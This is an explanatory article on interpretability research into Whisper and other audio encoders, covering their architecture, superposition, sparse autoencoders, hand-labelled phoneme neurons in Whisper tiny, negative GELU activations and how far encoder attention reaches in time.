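# Neurons and sparse features in Whisper and other audio encoders

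## How audio encoders work and what counts as a feature

An audio encoder is a neural network that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers. Another network can use these vectors to transcribe the speech, recognize the speaker or name a background noise. The first half of Whisper, the speech recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022, is an audio encoder. Sadov notes in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* that a single version of Whisper had more than four million downloads in November 2024.

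Nobody chose what the numbers in these vectors stand for. Training adjusted millions of weights until the transcripts were accurate, and nobody can tell by reading the weights which ones affect how the encoder handles an "m", Spanish or a barking dog. Interpretability researchers try to find out by watching individual units while the encoder processes audio. These units are either neurons, which are single numbers inside the network, or sparse features, which are directions that a second, smaller network learns from the encoder's activity. For both, researchers want to know which sounds activate the unit and how changing it affects the transcript.

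### Thirty seconds of audio in Whisper

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments. Each segment has 16,000 samples a second, or 480,000 in all. A fixed, unlearned calculation converts the samples into a log-mel spectrogram, a grid whose columns are moments in time and whose rows are frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces pitch. Each entry gives the energy in one band at one moment, on a logarithmic scale. Each column summarizes 25 milliseconds of sound, and a new column starts every 10 milliseconds, so a segment has 3,000 columns. The original models use 80 frequency bands and later ones use 128, according to *DiCoW* (2025).

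Two convolution layers come next. Each computes its output from three neighbouring columns at a time, and the second moves forward two columns per step, so 3,000 columns become 1,500 positions, which are the encoder's frames. The frames are spaced 20 milliseconds apart, but after the two convolutions each one already depends on five spectrogram columns, or about 65 milliseconds of sound.

Every frame now holds a vector, which a stack of transformer blocks revises. Each block has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network, or MLP. Attention gives each frame a weighted mixture of information from the other frames. The MLP works on each frame separately. It expands the vector to four times its width, applies a nonlinear function called GELU to every number, and shrinks the result to the original width. The numbers in the wide middle layer are the neurons. Attention and the MLP each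 add their results to the frame's vector. This running sum is the residual stream, and at any depth it forms a grid of 1,500 frames by the width of the model.

| Whisper size | Encoder blocks | Width of residual stream | MLP neurons per block | Parameters (whole model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 4 | 384 | 1,536 | 39 million |
| Base | 6 | 512 | 2,048 | 74 million |
| Small | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 244 million |
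| Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 769 million |
| Large | 32 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 1,550 million |

The second half of Whisper, the decoder, writes the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the text so far and the output of the last encoder layer. It receives nothing directly from the spectrogram or earlier encoder layers, so all its information about the sound comes through that last layer. Before any words, the decoder processes a short series of markers: one that opens the transcript, one for the language (out of 99), one for the task (transcription or translation into English), and optionally one that turns timestamps off.

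Some training segments contained no speech, and for these Whisper was trained to predict a special no-speech marker right after the opening marker. The probability that the decoder assigns to this marker at that point is the no-speech probability. The decoding program records this probability separately and keeps the marker itself out of the output, as shown in a copy of OpenAI's code on Hugging Face, *sovits5.0 / whisper /decoding.py*. Radford and colleagues found that the no-speech probability alone was not enough to recognize silence. They got better results by treating a segment as empty when this probability exceeded 0.6 and the average log-probability of the output tokens fell below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. Even so, Whisper sometimes produces fluent text for pure noise.

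### Encoders with other training

Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet, 117,000 of them in 96 languages other than English. Self-supervised encoders, such as HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021), learn without transcripts. HuBERT's seven convolution layers reduce the raw waveform to one frame per 20 milliseconds, the same spacing as Whisper's. During training, the program hides stretches of ten frames, and the network predicts each hidden frame's category from the surrounding sound.

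The categories come from k-means, an algorithm that groups similar frames. In the first round, it sorts frames into 100 clusters by a simple description of their spectrum. In the second, it sorts them into 500 clusters by their activations in the sixth layer of the network trained in the first round. HuBERT Base has 12 blocks of width 768, the same as the encoder of Whisper small, which makes the two convenient to compare. Their training data differ greatly, though, as HuBERT Base was trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks (the larger versions were trained on 60,000).

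*WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same method but mixes noise or a second voice into some training clips, covering at most half of any clip. The network must still predict the categories of the original speech, so it has to keep track of which voice is the main one. The researchers wanted an encoder that would work for both speaker recognition and transcription. These tasks conflict because speaker recognition depends on differences between voices that don't change a transcript. The training set had 94,000 hours of audio, including podcasts and recordings from the European Parliament.

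Other encoders learn to label sounds. Gong, Chung and Glass (2021) trained *AST*, a transformer, on AudioSet, a collection of about two million ten-second YouTube clips with 527 possible labels. AST cuts the spectrogram into overlapping squares, each 16 columns wide and 16 frequency bands high, which gives about 1,200 squares for a ten-second clip. Each position in AST therefore covers a patch of time and frequency and does not correspond to a 20-millisecond frame in Whisper or HuBERT.

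### Phonemes and articulatory features

Whisper has to produce words, so speech sounds are the natural place to start looking for features. A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes words in a language. For example, "mug" and "rug" differ only in their first phoneme. A phoneme usually lasts for several frames, and it is not the same as a letter, since the two letters "sh" can spell a single phoneme.

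Phoneticians describe consonants by articulatory features, which are properties of how a speaker makes the sound. Voicing is whether the vocal folds vibrate, place is where in the mouth the air is obstructed, and manner is the kind of obstruction, such as a full closure or a narrow gap that makes a hiss. The first consonants in "bat" and "pat" have the same place (both lips) and manner (a closure followed by a release) but differ in voicing.

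Sparse features and articulatory features share a name by accident, but a sparse feature can correspond to an articulatory one. Sadov lists a sparse feature in Whisper tiny that is active on both "p" and "b". It responds to two things if the labels are phonemes, but to one if they include "stop made with the lips". Whether a unit counts as monosemantic (responding to one kind of thing) or polysemantic (responding to several unrelated kinds) thus depends partly on the researcher's labels.

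### Neurons, directions and superposition

There is a good reason to inspect MLP neurons one at a time, but no comparable reason to inspect individual coordinates of the residual stream, because nothing in the design makes a coordinate more meaningful than any other direction. Transformer blocks take information from the stream through matrix multiplications and put it back by addition. If someone rotated every vector in the stream in the same way and adjusted the matrices to compensate, the model's output would not change, yet every coordinate would hold a different mixture of the old ones.

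In the MLP, rotation no longer cancels out, because GELU acts on each number separately. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. ReLU, a simpler function, sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by a quarter turn first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The axes therefore matter, and training may line up meaningful directions with them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this a privileged basis and normally keep the word "neuron" for its axes. They warn that a privileged basis makes such alignment possible but does not guarantee it. Sadov points out that the residual stream is not perfectly neutral in practice either, because common training algorithms keep separate statistics for each coordinate,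 which can make some coordinates stand out.

Many neurons are polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

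Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). To read the features back, we take the dot product of this vector with each feature's direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which recovers the original strengths. If the first two features are present together, the same procedure returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the right features at half their strength. If all three are present, the directions sum to zero and none of them can be recovered. The arrangement works as long as few features are active at once. The first coordinate alone is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for either of the others, so it can't distinguish the second feature from the third.

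Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, the networks stored more of them, which interfered with one another.

Superposition seems plausible for audio because most frames contain only a few of the sounds an encoder might need to distinguish, but polysemantic neurons could also have other causes. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each requiring a different prediction. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives the lower loss even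 without the overlapping directions that define superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, one has to find the directions before one can study them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do this. It takes an activation vector x from one layer of a trained network and rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, who applied the method to Whisper and HuBERT, write it as two equations:

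f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first equation turns x into a longer list f(x), with one activation for each sparse feature. The function σ, such as ReLU, sets many entries to zero. The second equation rebuilds the vector. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the activations determine how much of each direction to add. The terms b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets. Whisper small's vectors have 768 coordinates, and the AudioSAE dictionary for that model has eight times as many entries, or 6,144.

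In the standard version, training minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total activation, weighted by λ. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the largest few activations. The toy example shows why low reconstruction error is not enough. With the three directions above as the dictionary, activations of 1, 0 and 0 reconstruct the vector (1, 0) perfectly, but so do activations of 2, 1 and 1, because the three directions sum to zero. The penalty favors the first solution, which uses only one feature and has a total activation of 1 rather than 4.

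The SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations using few features at a time. Its training doesn't use phoneme labels or even the transcript, so a person has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. Bricken and colleagues take no firm position on whether a network is really composed of such features or they are a convenient description after the fact.

### Correlating, reading and editing

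Researchers may say that a unit "represents" the sound "l" based on any of three kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions.

The most common evidence that a unit represents a feature is a correlation. For example, the unit is active on frames that contain an "l" and quiet elsewhere. Researchers often begin with the top-activating clips, the recordings on which the unit is most active. This is quick but shows only the strongest activations, and a unit that responds to "l" at full strength may respond to "r" or "w" at half strength. A correlation can also come from the dataset. If all the laughter in it was recorded with one microphone, a unit that seems to respond to laughter may be responding to the microphone.

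A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a label from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new recordings, the layer contains the information in an accessible form, but the network may not use it. Sadov recounts earlier work showing that a linear layer can identify background sounds from activations deep inside Whisper's encoder, although those sounds don't belong in a transcript. A probe that uses the whole activation vector also provides little information about any one unit.

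Finding out what a unit does requires changing it. Ablation sets its activation to zero or to its average, and steering raises or lowers the activation while the model runs. If turning up a supposed "l" feature makes Whisper write "log" where the speaker said "dog", the feature affects the output in the way its label predicts. Researchers often combine these interventions with classifiers. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) first trained linear classifiers to predict which recordings without speech would make Whisper hallucinate text, then edited the features that those classifiers relied on most.

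Edits need controls, because a large enough edit in almost any direction will damage a transcript. An edit is informative when it changes the transcript in a specific way and similar edits to other features do not produce the same change. With an SAE, the edited vector is usually an imperfect reconstruction, so the fair comparison is with the transcript that Whisper produces from the unedited reconstruction. HuBERT and WavLM do not output text, so researchers have to measure an edit's effect in later layers or through a classifier or decoder that they add.

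## Phoneme neurons in Whisper tiny

Long before Whisper, researchers found units that respond to particular speech sounds. In *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks* (1989), Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish the Japanese consonants "b", "d" and "g". Its first hidden layer had only eight units, each connected to 30 milliseconds of spectrogram, so the researchers could draw all the weights and interpret them by eye. One unit responded when the second formant, a band of energy produced by resonance in the mouth and throat, started near 1,600 Hz and then moved, as it does in "do". Another responded to a steady second formant near 1,800 Hz, as in "da". Later layers classified both patterns as "d". The unit that marked the start of the vowel was active all the time except at that moment, so looking only at its highest activations would not have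 revealed what it did.

Larger networks have too many weights to read this way, so later researchers measured responses instead. Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani (2015), in *Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories*, found units selective for manner and place of articulation in the first hidden layer of a phoneme recognizer, and this selectivity became clearer in deeper layers. Units selective for the same feature responded most strongly to different examples of it, as if each covered one way of pronouncing it. In a French recognizer, Pellegrini and Mouysset (2016), in *Inferring phonemic classes from CNN activation maps using clustering techniques*, found a first-layer filter whose response to vowels depended on how open the mouth was but hardly on whether the tongue was at the front or the back.

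Those networks learned from phoneme labels, but Whisper learned only from text, so a network that outputs letters is a closer comparison. Andreas Krug and his colleagues studied one with a method that Krug introduced in *Neuron Activation Profiles for Interpreting Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (2018). They averaged the network's activations over all the frames that contain a given phoneme and subtracted the average over the whole dataset, which left a profile of what is particular to that phoneme. The later version of the method, in *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (Krug and colleagues, 2021), also weighted each activation by its influence on the output. In the fifth of twelve layers, phonemes with similar profiles formed recognizable clusters. One held "n" and "ng", another "s", "z" and "sh", and another only "k", "p", "b" and "g". In the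 last layer, the clusters no longer matched any phonetic category. A network that outputs letters can therefore form phonetic categories in its earlier layers, although the evidence here depends partly on judgment. Layer five had the worst phoneme clusters of any layer by the researchers' own numerical score, and they preferred it because its clusters made phonetic sense. The profiles also describe whole layers, so they give little information about any one neuron.

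### Fifty neurons labelled by ear

*Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (EllenaR, 2023) is an early study of single neurons in Whisper. Ellena Reid did the work at SERI MATS, a mentoring program for AI safety researchers, under the supervision of Lee Sharkey. She studied a speech recognizer because she expected general-purpose models to soon take in audio as well as text, and thought researchers who cannot interpret a model's inputs are unlikely to understand how the rest of the model processes them.

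Reid used Whisper tiny, the smallest version, and focused on the location named block.2.mlp.1 in the code. Blocks are numbered from zero, so this is the third of the encoder's four blocks. In the code that Sadov reproduces, step 0 of the MLP widens the vector and step 1 applies GELU, so the recorded values are the neurons' activations after GELU.

A program ran 10,000 two-second clips through the encoder and picked out, for each neuron, the clips on which it was most active. Reid then turned up the volume around the frame where the activation peaked, so that the sound at that instant stood out from the rest of the clip, and wrote down what she heard. She published the results for the first 50 neurons. Forty have a label, and the other ten are marked "N/A". Sorted by kind, they look like this:

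| Kind of sound | Neurons | Reid's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Consonants | 20 | "m", "j/ch/sh", "c/q", "w" (three neurons), "l" (two), "r", "ch", "p" (two), "th" (two), "g", "b/d", "d", "n", "q", "s" |
| Vowels | 10 | "e/a", "i" (two), "I" (two), "vowels", "u/A", "a", "A/E/I", "e/i" |
| Short words and sound sequences | 6 | "is", "the", "st", "air", "or/all", "eer" |
| Unclear | 1 | "l" or "I" |
| Not speech | 3 | white noise (two), microphone |
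| No label | 10 | |

The one unclear label is neuron 16's, which is a lower-case "l" in the forum post and a capital "I" in the version of *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* on Reid's site. One of the two is probably a typo. The site also describes the microphone neuron more fully, as "microphone turning on", and has recordings for some of the neurons.

Training doesn't put a layer's neurons in any meaningful order, so the first 50 are about as good as a random sample of the layer's 1,536. On that assumption, 40 labels out of 50 suggest that the same listener would have found a label for between 67% and 89% of the layer. That is a high proportion for such a simple method, and Reid is unlikely to have just come across a few unusually clear neurons.

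Reid's label for neuron 0 is good evidence that the neuron's highest activations fall on "m", but these are a small sample of its activity. Two seconds of audio make about 100 frames, so the 10,000 clips contain about a million, and even a hundred top-activating clips per neuron would sample one frame in 10,000. We can't tell from the label how many of the other "m" sounds in the dataset leave the neuron inactive, or how often it is moderately active on something else. We also can't tell whether the neuron responds to "m" itself or to something that comes with it, such as the low hum of air passing through the nose. Three neurons have the label "w". They may duplicate one another, or they may respond to different pronunciations of "w", as the units of Nagamine and colleagues did with articulatory features, but a one-letter label is the same in both cases.

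The labels also use English letters rather than phonetic symbols. No neuron is labeled "k", but one is labeled "c/q" and another "q", and "c" and "q" usually spell the sound "k" in English. The label "th" could mean the first sound of "thin", the first sound of "this", or both.

Reid could have tested how much the labels depend on her ear by having a second listener label the clips without seeing her answers. She could also have included clips cut at random frames, to measure how often a listener hears a shared sound in clips that have none. Recordings with phoneme annotations would allow a stronger test, because a program could count hits and misses for every neuron over every frame. Krug's group chose the TIMIT dataset for its annotations, and Whisper could process the same recordings. Reid mentions a different weakness, that top-activating clips can only contain sounds in the dataset.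 She suggests generating audio that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, although Krug and colleagues warn that inputs made this way for speech networks often don't sound like speech.

### The other blocks

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, asked in a comment on the forum post whether Reid had looked at other layers. Reid replied that she could not find any "listenable" features in layers 0 and 1, and guessed that neurons there respond to frequency patterns that people don't recognize as sounds.

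This seems to conflict with the finding by Nagamine and colleagues of phonetic selectivity from the first hidden layer on, but both results could be right. A neuron that responds to any burst of energy above 4,000 Hz, for example, would look selective for "s" and "sh" when its responses were averaged over thousands of annotated frames, because those sounds have a lot of energy in that range. A listener who played its top clips might hear an "s", a cymbal and a rustle of paper, and find no phonetic pattern. The two networks were also trained differently, and a network trained on phoneme labels is more likely to separate phonemes early. Reid's answer therefore reflects what she could hear in the first two blocks, but doesn't show that they lack phonetic information.

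*Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* gives three examples of last-block neurons on Reid's site, one for "f", one for "said" and one for "way/wait". Two of the three are for whole words, which would fit a progression from frequencies through phonemes to longer stretches of speech, but three hand-picked neurons are far too few to establish that progression.

### Sadov's replication

In November 2024, Sadov repeated the search with his own software, which draws the spectrogram of each clip and marks the frames where a chosen neuron is active. He used recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings. He reports that the strongest activations of the first 50 neurons matched Reid's table.

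The replication makes it unlikely that the labels come from a bug in Reid's code or a quirk of her clips. It is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because Sadov knew each label when he checked whether it fitted. He disagreed about one neuron, number 38, which Reid labelled a microphone neuron. The notes to his code (ksadov, *FREUD*) suggest, with a question mark, that it is most active at the start of an exclamation. A microphone switching on and an exclamation both begin with a jump in loudness, so the two listeners may have described the same thing in different recordings.

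Sadov also looked beyond the first 50 neurons. He found that neurons with a recognizable meaning usually responded to sounds rather than anything broader. Two possible exceptions he lists are neuron 38, which responds to exclamations, and neuron 1110, which is active just before pauses where a transcript would have a comma.

The same notes contain something close to a control. Sadov ran the same search on single coordinates of the residual stream after the same block, and these did not yield features that a person could understand. One coordinate, for example, alternated between high and low values about every 0.7 seconds. This is what the rotation argument predicts for the residual stream. It also answers part of the worry about random clips. If listeners could hear a phoneme in any set of recordings, Sadov should have heard them here too. (Reid had expected the coordinates to be uninformative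 and trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead, which gave her phoneme-like features there as well.)

### Quieter sounds from the same neuron

Reid also listened to clips from lower ranges of activation, and published the results for neurons 1 and 3. She writes that such neurons seem to respond to a single phoneme if you hear only the top clips, but that other phonemes appear at lower activations. The recordings on her site contain "sh", "ch" and "j" for neuron 1, and "c" and "g" for neuron 3. She concluded that acoustic neurons are polysemantic, like many neurons in language and image models.

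These are much milder cases than the language-model neuron that responded to academic citations and Korean text. "Ch" and "j" differ only in voicing, as do the hard "c" of "cat" and the "g" of "gap". "Sh" is roughly a "ch" without the closure at the start. Neuron 3 may respond to a single articulatory feature, a closure at the back of the mouth.

When Sadov repeated the test on neuron 1, he heard "sh", "tr", "s", "ch" and "dr" at the lower activation levels. "Tr" and "dr" fit with the others because many English speakers pronounce "train" almost as "chrain" and "drain" almost as "jrain". Sadov pointed out that all these sounds resemble "j", and proposed that the neuron's activation measures certainty, with a high value meaning that the sound is almost surely a "j" and a lower value meaning that it might be.

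A simpler possible reading is that the activation tracks how closely a sound resembles a "j". Before GELU, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its input vector, which measures how well that vector matches a fixed pattern. A clear "sh" partly matches a "j" pattern, so it would produce a middling activation even if nothing about the sound were uncertain. Annotated recordings could help distinguish the two readings. If the activation tracks certainty, the share of frames that contain a "j" should rise steadily with it, and a "j" partly masked by noise should produce a lower activation than a clean one. If it tracks resemblance, a clear "sh" should produce about the same middling activation every time, however easily the rest of the network recognizes it as "sh". Neither Reid nor Sadov reports the share of frames containing a "j" at each activation level.

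### Negative activations and the shape of GELU

Sadov also found that the most negative activations of neuron 0, the "m" neuron, fell on "m" as well. He could not reconcile this with the idea that a neuron's activation stands for the presence of a phoneme, because one would then expect strongly negative values where the phoneme is definitely absent. The notes in *FREUD* describe the same tendency across the first 50 neurons.

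Isolated negative activations of neuron 1 tended to fall on "s", and sometimes on "r" or "t". Negative activations between −0.17 and −0.15 also appeared directly before and after strong positive ones. Sadov called this "bookending" and took it as evidence that the neuron does not encode its phoneme linearly.

There is a plainer explanation, which is an inference from the formula for GELU and not a published finding. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, define the function as

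GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below x. According to the documentation of PyTorch, the software library that Whisper uses, this exact form is the default, and Whisper's code does not change it. Between the large negative inputs, which come out close to zero, and the positive ones, the curve dips below zero. Setting its slope to zero gives

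Φ(x) + x · φ(x) = 0

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The solution is x ≈ −0.75, and the output there is about −0.17.

No neuron in this layer can therefore have an activation below −0.17, however negative its input. The bookends that Sadov saw are at the bottom of the dip, and outputs between −0.17 and −0.15 can only come from inputs between about −1.09 and −0.47. An input of −3 would indicate a much worse match with the neuron's pattern, but it gives an output of only −0.004. A search for the most negative outputs thus misses the frames where the phoneme is most clearly absent and returns frames where the input is a little below zero.

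The bookends follow if the input rises and falls smoothly. Suppose it sits at −3 during other sounds, climbs to 3 in the middle of a "j", and drops back again. With made-up inputs for nine successive frames, GELU gives these outputs:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −3 | −2 | −0.75 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.75 | −2 | −3 |
| Output | −0.004 | −0.05 | −0.17 | 0.84 | 3.00 | 0.84 | −0.17 | −0.05 | −0.004 |

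The input has a single peak, but the output dips on either side of it. If the input jumped from −3 to 1 between one frame and the next, it would skip the values that produce the dip, and there would be no bookend.

The same reasoning applies to Sadov's other observations. A faint "m", or the first frame of a clear one, could raise neuron 0's input from far below zero to around −0.75, where GELU's output is lowest, so the neuron's most negative outputs would occur on "m". For neuron 1, "s" resembles "j" less than "sh" or "ch" does, and may often raise the input only to about −0.75. The neuron's input could still be a single graded scale, running from sounds quite unlike "j" through "s" and "sh" to "j" itself. The odd behavior would then come from GELU, whose output returns towards zero as the input falls below −0.75.

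Recording the same neurons at block.2.mlp.0, before GELU, would test this explanation. The frames with bookends should have inputs near −0.75, and the lowest inputs of neuron 0 should fall on sounds that are nothing like "m". If the lowest inputs also fell on "m", the explanation would be wrong.

Even if it is right, the negative values may still matter to the model. Recent work on language models has found that they do matter there, although interpretability researchers have often ignored them by treating GELU as if it were ReLU. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) selected about 1% of the neurons in each layer, those whose inputs were distributed least like a bell curve, and replaced only their negative inputs with zero. The models became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To do equal damage to the models'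 general ability to predict text, they had to do the same to between 20% and 50% of the most ordinary neurons, and that left grammar largely intact. These models use SiLU, which dips below zero as GELU does, but further. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a language-model neuron in which negative SiLU outputs play a crucial part.

Whisper passes the −0.17 to the next matrix multiplication, so later layers could use it, for instance to locate the edges of a "j". Replacing this layer's negative outputs with zero and comparing the transcripts would show whether later layers use them.

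## How far the Whisper encoder looks in time

To label a neuron, Reid listened to the sound around the frame where the neuron was most active. This works only if the activation depends mainly on nearby sound, but attention in Whisper's encoder can bring in information from anywhere in the 30-second segment. Reid therefore ran three tests on Whisper tiny and concluded that attention in its encoder is highly localized.

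### Following attention through the layers

An attention layer gives each frame a row of 1,500 weights, one for every frame it can read from, and the rows together form a matrix A. The matrix for one layer understates how far information travels, because a frame in the second block may read from a neighbor that picked up something more distant in the first. Reid combined the layers with an existing method for explaining transformers, which updates a running matrix R once per layer:

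Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ + Āₜ₊₁ Rₜ

Āₜ = E[∇Aₜ ∘ Aₜ]

Here t counts layers, ∇Aₜ is the gradient of the model's output with respect to each attention weight, and ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. A large weight therefore counts for little if changing it would hardly affect the output. E is an average over the layer's heads, which are separate attention calculations that run side by side (Whisper tiny has six per layer). R starts as the identity matrix I, in which each frame depends only on itself. After four blocks it is

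R = (I + Ā₄)(I + Ā₃)(I + Ā₂)(I + Ā₁)

Multiplying out this product gives one term for every route information can take. For example, Ā₃Ā₁ represents information that moves between frames in the first and third blocks and stays in the same frame in the other two.

Reid plotted the result for one recording. During the speech, the large entries were close to the diagonal, so frames depended mostly on their neighbors. The speech ended at about frame 500, or 10 seconds, and all the later frames attended back to that point, which was almost 20 seconds away for the last silent frames. The plot is only a rough guide to influence, since the method ignores the MLPs and the size of the vectors that attention passes along.

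### Limiting the attention window

For the second test, Reid let each frame attend only to the k nearest positions on either side. The audio was a short clip from the interview show *Hot Ones*.

| k | Time on each side | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Whole segment | "hot ones. The show where celebrities answer hot questions while feeding even hotter wings." |
| 100 | 2 s | Same opening, but ending "what feeding, eating hot wings", and then "I am Shana Evans. I'm Join Today." |
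| 75 | 1.5 s | "The show with celebrities and their hot questions, what feeding, eating hot wings", and then "Hi, I'm Shannon, and I'm joined today." |
| 50 | 1 s | "The show where celebrities enter hot questions, what leading, what leading, what are we." |
| 20 | 0.4 s | "I'm joined today" |
| 10 | 0.2 s | Nothing |

Reid called the transcript at k = 75 reasonably accurate, which is generous, because it has 15 errors when measured against the 14-word unrestricted transcript, a word error rate of 107%. Seven of the errors are extra words at the end. These sound like the show's host, Sean Evans, introducing himself and a guest, so they may be real speech that the unrestricted model left out. Reid doesn't give the true wording. Without the extra words, there are still eight errors at k = 75 and three at k = 100.

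The test used one clip and the smallest Whisper model, and it mixes two effects. A narrow window removes information, but it also forces the attention layers to spread their weights in ways that never occurred in training. The collapse at k = 20 therefore doesn't prove that 0.4 seconds is too little context for recognizing speech. *Moonshine v2* (2026) describes a recognizer built from the start with encoder layers that attend to only 16 earlier frames and at most four later ones.

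A frame with a 1.5-second window in each layer can still use sound from further away, because the windows add up over the layers. In *Moonshine v2*, four layers each look 80 milliseconds ahead, so the encoder can use up to 320 milliseconds of later audio. By the same arithmetic, Whisper tiny's four blocks at k = 75 can bring in sound from up to six seconds away on either side.

### Local heads and far-looking heads

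Neel Nanda suggested in a comment that Reid measure how far each head attends. Reid replied that about four of the six heads in each layer were highly local, and that she could limit them to k = 10 without making the transcript worse. The other one or two carried information across time, and limiting them caused the damage in the table. This explains why the same window can leave an empty transcript when it applies to every head. Reid gave no figures for individual heads.

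Another researcher later plotted the first head of each block in Whisper tiny for one recording. The pattern was a sharp diagonal in the first block and a wider one in the second and third. In the last block, the head attended mostly to the early part of the recording. Reid found far-looking heads in every block, so one head per block is too few to tell whether the last block is special. Later layers don't look further in every speech transformer. In *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers*, Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020) found that attention became more diagonal in the upper encoder layers. They could replace those attention layers with feed-forward layers, which can't move information between frames, without losing accuracy.

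Some of Whisper's locality comes from its positional encodings, fixed patterns added to each frame's vector to mark its position in the segment. *Speaking Clearly* (2025) describes the effect of removing them on a recording of someone counting from one to four and back. In a middle layer, a measure of how diagonal the attention was fell from 0.031 to 0.005, and attention began to connect the repeated words. The layer can evidently match distant frames by their content, but with the encodings in place it attends mostly to nearby frames.

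### Whisper retrained with less context

Developers who want Whisper to transcribe live speech have to restrict its attention, because later audio hasn't arrived yet. They retrain the model with the restriction, which removes one of the two problems with Reid's test, and they measure errors on whole datasets. Durmus, Okan and colleagues (2025), in *WhisperKit*, divided the 30-second segment into blocks and retrained the encoder of Whisper large-v3-turbo, a version with a smaller decoder. They tested it on audiobook readings from LibriSpeech and on company earnings calls:

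| What each frame can attend to | WER, LibriSpeech | WER, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Whole segment | 1.93% | 11.55% |
| Its own 15-second block | 2.25% | 12.85% |
| Its own 10-second block | 3.39% | 13.86% |
| Its own 5-second block | 25.58% | 39.75% |
| Its own 5-second block and all earlier ones | 2.32% | 12.89% |

The last two versions have the same access to later audio, so the gap of 23 points on LibriSpeech must come from access to earlier blocks. That access lets frames just after a block boundary use the start of a word that the boundary has cut in two. Without it, the first frame of a block has no history. The gap therefore doesn't show that every frame needs more than five seconds of history.

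Whisper's silent frames attend far back to the end of the speech, but the model can apparently learn to do without this. In the version with 15-second blocks, if a recording is shorter than 15 seconds, the second block is all silence and its frames can't attend to any speech, yet the error rate hardly rises.

Krichli, Raj and Keshet (2025), in *CarelessWhisper*, restricted access to later audio much more, letting frames attend to everything earlier but nothing beyond the current chunk of 40 to 300 milliseconds. On the clean part of LibriSpeech, the error rate of Whisper large-v2 rose from 2.70% to 5.29% with 300-millisecond chunks and 7.76% with 40-millisecond chunks. Part of this increase comes from the decoder, which also had to start transcribing before it had the whole recording. *Adapting Whisper for Streaming Speech Recognition via Two-Pass Decoding* (2025) gives the example of "$1.3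 million", which may come out as "1.3 million dollars" with short chunks because "dollars", the word that determines the format, comes last.

These error rates indicate how much context a retrained model needs, which may differ from how much the original model uses. *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (Meng, Goldwater and Tang, 2025) directly measured how much context HuBERT uses, by removing all the audio outside a window around a frame and checking how much the frame's vector changed. It concluded that HuBERT uses about two seconds of audio on either side of the frame. Gradients showed that audio close to the frame has most of the influence, which falls off steeply in both directions. The amount of context grew from the first layer to the seventh and then leveled off.

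Meng and colleagues also trained three small transformers to recognize pitch, phonemes and words. The word model used the most context, and HuBERT's upper layers used an amount closer to the phoneme model's. Whisper has to produce words, so it may well use more context than HuBERT, but they left Whisper for future work. We would learn more about Whisper from this kind of measurement than from attention plots.

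### Deleting words from the encoder's output

In her third test, Reid changed the encoder's output before passing it to the decoder. She ran the encoder on the *Hot Ones* clip and on an empty recording, then replaced part of the clip's output with the output at the same positions from the empty recording. Replacing positions 0 to 50, the first second, removed "hot ones" from the transcript and left the rest intact. Replacing positions 150 to 175, from 3 to 3.5 seconds, produced "The show where celebrities while feeding even hotter wings."

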